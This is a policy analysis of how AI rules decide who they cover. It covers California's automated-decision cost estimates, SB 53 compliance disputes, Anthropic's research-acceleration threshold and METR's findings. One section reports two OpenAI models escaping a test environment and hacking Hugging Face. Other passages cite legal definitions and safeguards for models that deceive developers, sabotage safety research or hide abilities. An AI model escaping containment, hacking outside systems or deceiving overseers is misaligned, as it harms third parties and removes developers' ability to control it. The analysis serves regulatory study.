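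| | Original proposal | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Also tools that substantially help a person decide | Only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making |
| Uses covered | Significant decisions, extensive profiling and some training of AI | Significant decisions, such as those about jobs or loans |
| Businesses covered | 13,082 to 52,326 | 5,233 |
| First-year cost | $835 million | About $142 million |

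For the original proposal, the agency assumed that compliance would take four to six hours a day for 60 working days. At a software developer's wage, that came to between $21,874 and $32,810 per business. The agency had no data on how many businesses used the technology in the ways the rules covered, so it calculated the cost for 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 businesses subject to the state's privacy law. The results ranged from $358 million to $1.4 billion, and it used their average.

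The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) estimates that the final rules cover 10% of businesses. Staff told the agency's board that the first-year cost had fallen by 83%, mainly because the rules no longer covered behavioural advertising, which means adverts chosen by tracking what people do online (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Board Meeting*, 2025).

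The trigger accounts for the whole reduction. The three original scenarios average 58.3% of businesses, and going from that to 10% is a cut of 83%. The agency therefore seems to have kept the same cost per business, even though it dropped some duties, including one to check that technology for identifying people by their bodies doesn't discriminate.

However, neither percentage came from counting businesses. The agency based the 10% on its "knowledge and expertise", and staff told the board that they hadn't had much time for the analysis. If the agency had used its lowest original scenario, 25%, the same change would have been a 60% cut. A narrower trigger made the rules much cheaper, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 83%.

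The agency's estimate for the whole package, which also includes cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion over ten years. National Law Review (2025) reported a projected first-year saving of about $2.25 billion. Some of that saving came from an accounting change. The agency had first assumed that 10% to 50% of businesses, depending on their size, already followed a recognised security framework and would need 30% less work for an audit. It later decided that existing law already required all businesses to follow one, so it applied the 30% reduction to all of them, although this saved nothing for a business without a framework. The Pentagon makes a similar assumption when it estimates costs for contractors.

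Business groups thought the original estimate was too low. CMC (2024), a consultancy working for the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that the estimate omitted companies based in other states. The agency put no dollar value on the benefits of the automated-decision rules, so its figures include what businesses save under the narrower trigger but not what the people who lost protection would have gained.

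### The price of avoiding California's rule

Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* warns that companies may escape the narrower definition by having people monitor decisions "in name only". To prevent this, the final rules require a human reviewer to know how to interpret the technology's output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

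The agency's wage figures give a rough idea of the incentive. Suppose a business makes 1,000 significant decisions a year, and a compliance officer earning $42.67 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing each. The reviews would cost about $7,100 a year. Complying with the rules would cost roughly $27,000 in the first year and $4,000 to $8,000 in later years. If the officer glanced at each decision for one minute, the cost would fall to about $700. At 10,000 decisions a year, ten-minute reviews would cost about $71,000, so complying would be cheaper, but one-minute glances would cost about $7,100.

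A business that avoids the rule by adding careful review may also reduce the danger, because a reviewer may catch mistakes. If its reviewers only glance at the output, the business is gaming the rule, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference.

### What frontier rules cost

Much less is known about the cost of frontier laws. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and owners of very large computing clusters. It estimated that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15. At the $100.61 an hour that California's agency used for lawyers, the 5,000 hours would cost about $500,000.

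The estimate covers the work of reporting but not the safety tests that the reports would describe. Salaries at AI companies are also far higher than the average lawyer's, but even at ten times the wage, the total would be $5 million.

California's legislature considered what SB 53 would cost the state. Fiscal analyses of Californian bills mainly cover government spending, such as running an incident-reporting system, so they are a poor source for estimating what developers will pay.

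The bill's history shows which costs legislators wanted to avoid. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare start-ups. It also proposed yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. By September, according to the same committee, legislators had responded to opponents by raising the threshold to $500 million, which reduced the number of companies with the heavier duties, and by removing the audits, which reduced what each company would have to do.

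SB 53 also lets developers put the required transparency information in a model card or system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model. For those developers, the extra cost should be small. If the law's other duties kept ten lawyers busy all year, the work would take about 20,000 hours, or $2 million at California's wage figure. A company with just over $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of it.

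Delay could cost much more than staff time. If a model will earn $1 billion a year, releasing it a month late postpones about $83 million in revenue. SB 53 should cause little delay because it doesn't make developers wait for official approval. A law requiring a licence before release could cause long delays.

The Commission's 2021 assessment predates the EU's duties for frontier models, so it doesn't cover their cost. There also seem to be no official cost estimates for the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers can meet those duties, or for the outside audits in Illinois. The closest guide to the price of an audit is California's original estimate for cybersecurity audits of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, which was $362,500, based on 1,250 hours at $290 an hour. A frontier safety audit could cost far more, since the auditors might have to test models as well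 as inspect records.

### Ten companies or fifty thousand

California's figures can also be used to compare an expensive duty on a few companies with cheaper duties on many. In a hypothetical example, one rule requires ten frontier developers to pay for a safety audit costing ten times as much as the $362,500 cybersecurity audit. Two other rules each apply to 50,000 ordinary businesses. One requires a half-hour change to a notice, which the agency priced at about $29, and the other requires a risk assessment, which it originally priced at $6,768.

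Suppose 100 AI developers each need 40 hours of a lawyer's time to add up their computing and revenue and check whether they are covered, and each ordinary business needs 10 hours to work out whether its software counts.

| | Audit, ten developers | Notice, 50,000 businesses | Risk assessment, 50,000 businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty, per company | $3.6 million | $29 | $6,768 |
| Duty, all companies | $36.3 million | $1.5 million | $338.4 million |
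| Checking, per company | $4,024 | $1,006 | $1,006 |
| Checking, all companies | $0.4 million | $50.3 million | $50.3 million |
| Total | $36.7 million | $51.8 million | $388.7 million |

The half-hour notice costs more in total than the audits, because businesses spend 34 times as much on working out whether they are covered as on changing the notice. If the trigger were clear enough to check in less than seven hours, the notice would cost less than the audits. When a cheap duty applies to many companies, simplifying the trigger can therefore save more money than lightening the duty.

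The agency's calculation for automated decisions includes only the 5,233 businesses it expects the rules to cover. The other 47,093 businesses also have to find out whether the rules apply to them. If each of the 52,326 businesses spent ten hours of a lawyer's time checking, that would add about $53 million to the first-year cost of $142 million.

Totals also don't show what share of a company's revenue compliance would take. An audit costing $3.6 million would take 0.7% of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million a year. California's privacy law covers some very small businesses because they trade in a lot of personal data. For one with $500,000 in revenue, the risk assessment and the ten hours of checking would take 1.6%.

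## The first frontier AI laws and company policies in operation

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and in August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Of the two best-documented disputes in California, one was about when a company has to add safeguards and the other was about when it has to report an incident. Neither depended on whether a model had passed 10²⁶ operations.

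### Which companies accept that they are covered

California keeps no public register of frontier developers. Companies that consider themselves covered by SB 53 mainly show it by publishing the documents the law requires, as Anthropic did in December 2025. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it was confident it complied with the law.

A developer that publishes nothing might be exempt or might be breaking the law, as with employers under New York City's hiring law. The uncertainty matters less here because there are few frontier developers. The leading models used about ten times the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so people would notice if one of their developers published nothing. If a model was close to the threshold, people could infer very little from its developer publishing nothing, since outside estimates of compute are often wrong by a factor of two.

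Companies' decisions on whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models were an early sign of their attitudes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign is still covered by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

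The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It doesn't have to announce a request for documents, so the public may not learn of its first steps for some time. Providers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

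SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. In these frameworks, companies write their own capability triggers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists several dangers and sets capability levels for each, such as "High" and "Critical". The company tests new models, an internal safety group reviews the results, and each level has its own safeguards.

In February 2026 OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53. The group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level in case a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in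 place.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that its framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

| Cybersecurity level | Long-range autonomy | Safeguards, as Midas reads the framework | Safeguards, as OpenAI reads it |
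|---|---|---|---|
| High | Shown | Required | Required |
| High | Not shown | Required | Not required |

OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex in the second row. The company had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that this evidence could not prove the model lacked the ability, especially since an earlier OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks without help. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

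Requiring two conditions made the safeguards easier to escape, as it did for Nvidia's chips, and OpenAI could not measure one of the conditions directly. OpenAI also treated a failure to show autonomy as enough for an exemption. When it assessed Astra's hacking ability later in the year, it applied a stricter standard by asking whether it could rule the danger out.

California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* puts the civil penalty at up to $1 million. A developer could lose far more if safeguards delayed a leading model by a month. A developer can also avoid later disputes by rewriting its framework, which SB 53 allows if the developer publishes the changes and a justification within 30 days.

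### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state officials concluded that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" helps explain why. It covers four kinds of event:

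- someone steals or alters a frontier model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A break-in that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion can count only under the last of these, which requires that the model deceive its developer as well as escape. The break-in therefore fell outside SB 53, even though the law covered the company.

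OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen the law and extend it to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law already applies to a developer from the start of a training run, but a model's transparency report is due only when the model is released. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that the request contradicts the assumption that companies always prefer fewer rules. The request is weak evidence that new duties would be cheap for everyone, since a large company can bear a fixed cost more easily than its smaller rivals.

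The California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it had served the company with a subpoena in late September, after opening a formal investigation into the incident in August. It also said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws in general. SB 53 is only one of those laws, so the subpoena doesn't show that officials suspect a breach of it.

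### Why one year is too short

Nobody outside government can yet count the incidents that companies have reported under SB 53, because the reports are confidential and the Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first anonymized summary until 2027. A low number could mean that the models were safe, that companies failed to report, or that the law's definition of an incident did not cover what happened, as with Hugging Face.

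The catastrophes that SB 53 is meant to prevent are also too rare for anyone to learn much from a single year about whether the law works. Suppose the law halves the annual chance of one from 2% to 1%. A 2026 without a catastrophe would then be 99% likely with the law and 98% likely without it.

Evidence of avoidance will also take time to appear. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, developers had already planned many of the models they released in 2026. Even after several years, there may be too few frontier developers for a count to show bunching.

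### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company can reach this threshold in two ways. The first is to have a single model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to double the pace at which its models improve.

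To judge whether the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic compares it with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. The choice of baseline can change the answer. For example, if a company's models gained 24 points on a capability scale in a year, that would be double an expected gain of 12 points, but only 1.6 times the gain in its best earlier period if that was 15 points a year.

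It must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, rather than more staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress. Anthropic meets the threshold if it either observes or expects the doubling.

Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's threshold definitions used to be simpler. The added detail makes disputes like the one that followed GPT-5.3-Codex less likely, but it also requires the company to make more separate judgements.

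### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic reports on these risks a few times a year, and METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed some of its reports. METR (2026) found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

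The August report came in a public version and a fuller private one, which Anthropic showed to METR. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two. Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it revised its statements about the threshold in each version of its prospectus:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
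| August | Private risk report | Best estimate just below 2 and probably too high, but a factor above 2 was plausible |
| 26 October | Prospectus | The company might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened once, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
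| 10 November | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold |

The last two entries are consistent because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's whole research effort. Anthropic said it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. American securities law makes companies liable for misleading investors in a prospectus. This gave Anthropic a reason to disclose the decision, which a company with no shares to sell would not have had.

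### What METR found

On 5 November, five days before that decision, METR published two studies. For the larger one, a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

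METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The published calculations use Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Calculation | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
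| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

A legal trigger set at 2 would have been very hard to apply to these results, because the main estimate is just under 2 and its confidence interval extends well above and below that threshold. METR suggests that the other figure, 1.4, may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

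METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. That would not meet a rule requiring AI to double progress by itself, but it could meet the standard in Anthropic's policy, which requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.

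METR's second study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the report's public version understated the acceleration. By METR's calculation, one indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97, which the public version presented as less than 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

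Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's reports. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's summary.

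### Doubling progress and doubling productivity

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argued in a personal capacity that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) also estimates how much faster the company's researchers must be working.

Models improve through better methods as well as more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate and overall progress still doubles, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing stays on its old path:

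speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour)

So making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about 10, because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about 12. Both numbers are rough, and the second is the kind of survey answer METR had criticised in May.

By the same formula, AI that doubled researchers' productivity would speed up the discovery of methods by only about 40%. If a legislature set a trigger at a doubling of productivity, it could therefore apply long before one set at a doubling of the rate of overall progress. Anthropic's policy distinguishes between the two measures.

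### Crossing a threshold on a forecast

A trigger based on expected progress can bring in precautions early enough to help. Test scores come from finished models, so they show an acceleration months after the research that caused it. A company that had to wait for a full year of doubled progress before adding precautions would add them a year late.

But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and its redactions also covered forecasts for future models. Two developers with identical test scores could reach opposite decisions, and an outsider could not tell which was right. If a law based heavy duties on expected acceleration, developers would have a reason to keep their forecasts low.

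Anthropic declared that it had crossed its own threshold, which a company trying to game the policy would not have done. But the consequences were fairly light. According to Zinner, the policy calls for recording critical AI development work, using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models, and doing more research on security and alignment. It doesn't require the company to stop. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had moved away from firm commitments in its policy, and it says it can't commit to the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry unless others adopt them too.

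### What California's reviewers recommend

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. The order revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including an emergency "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

The resulting report came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California, it recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under its recommendations, the state could order a developer to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January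 Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January.

Covering all developers would end disputes about compute, but "AI developer" would then become the trigger. Lawmakers would have to specify whether the term includes a student who fine-tunes a small model or a shop that builds a chatbot on someone else's model. Independent testing would also be far too expensive for most developers, so the state would probably need a second trigger to decide which ones require it.

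The California Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year. It must advise the legislature on whether "frontier developer" still describes companies at the frontier and whether "large frontier developer" still describes well-resourced ones. For its first report, the department considered only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, all of which predate the Hugging Face incident and METR's findings.

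A third review, *Trust but Verify* (2026), came from outside government. Scott Singer and twelve co-authors wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and it identifies the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape the law for years. It also calls on the state to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, strengthen independent testing and prepare for self-improving AI. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the study has joined OpenAI.

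AEI also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Judging by these studies and the state's November report, the argument in California is now mostly about what should follow transparency.

### AI research as a trigger of its own

Existing triggers are poorly suited to AI that speeds up AI research. The work happens inside the company, so it has no customers to count, and it isn't on any list of sensitive decisions. A compute threshold applies when a developer trains a model, but a developer could speed up its research by running thousands more copies of a model it already has. Under a capability trigger, developers test one model at a time. Anthropic judged that its newest model had not met the threshold, then decided a day later that the company as a whole had met it.

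The activity itself can also be dangerous. Anthropic warned investors that as AI does more of its research, it might lose track of parts of the work, to the point where people struggle to understand or control it. A safety rule that applies only from release would come too late to address this risk.

SB 53 covers part of the problem through the summaries of internal risk that large developers send the state. The November recommendations and SB 27 would go further and limit the activity itself. To do so, a law would have to define it, and the available definitions give different answers for the same company:

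| Definition | Source | Did Anthropic meet it in November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A model can design its successor without human input | Governor of California | Apparently not |
| AI fully automates AI research and development | *Trust but Verify* | Apparently not |
| One model could replace all research staff at a competitive cost | Anthropic's policy | No, and not close, according to Anthropic |
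| The pace of progress doubles, substantially because of AI | Anthropic's policy | Yes, on expected progress |

A trigger that covered only research done "without human input" would be easy to avoid, because a company could have an engineer approve each experiment, much as an employer can have someone glance at every hiring score. A trigger based on the pace of progress would be harder to avoid this way, but officials would have to make the same uncertain estimates as METR.

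SB 27 proposes limiting the computing used for self-improvement. Officials could measure this while the work was going on, but they would have trouble deciding which computing counts. If a developer used 40% of its computing for AI-run research on better models and relabeled a quarter of that as safety research, it would report only 30%. Evaluators could catch this by reading records of individual experiments, and the logs that Anthropic plans to keep under its own policy might be detailed enough. But those records would also reveal the developer's methods, so companies would probably accept inspection only by people bound to keep them secret.
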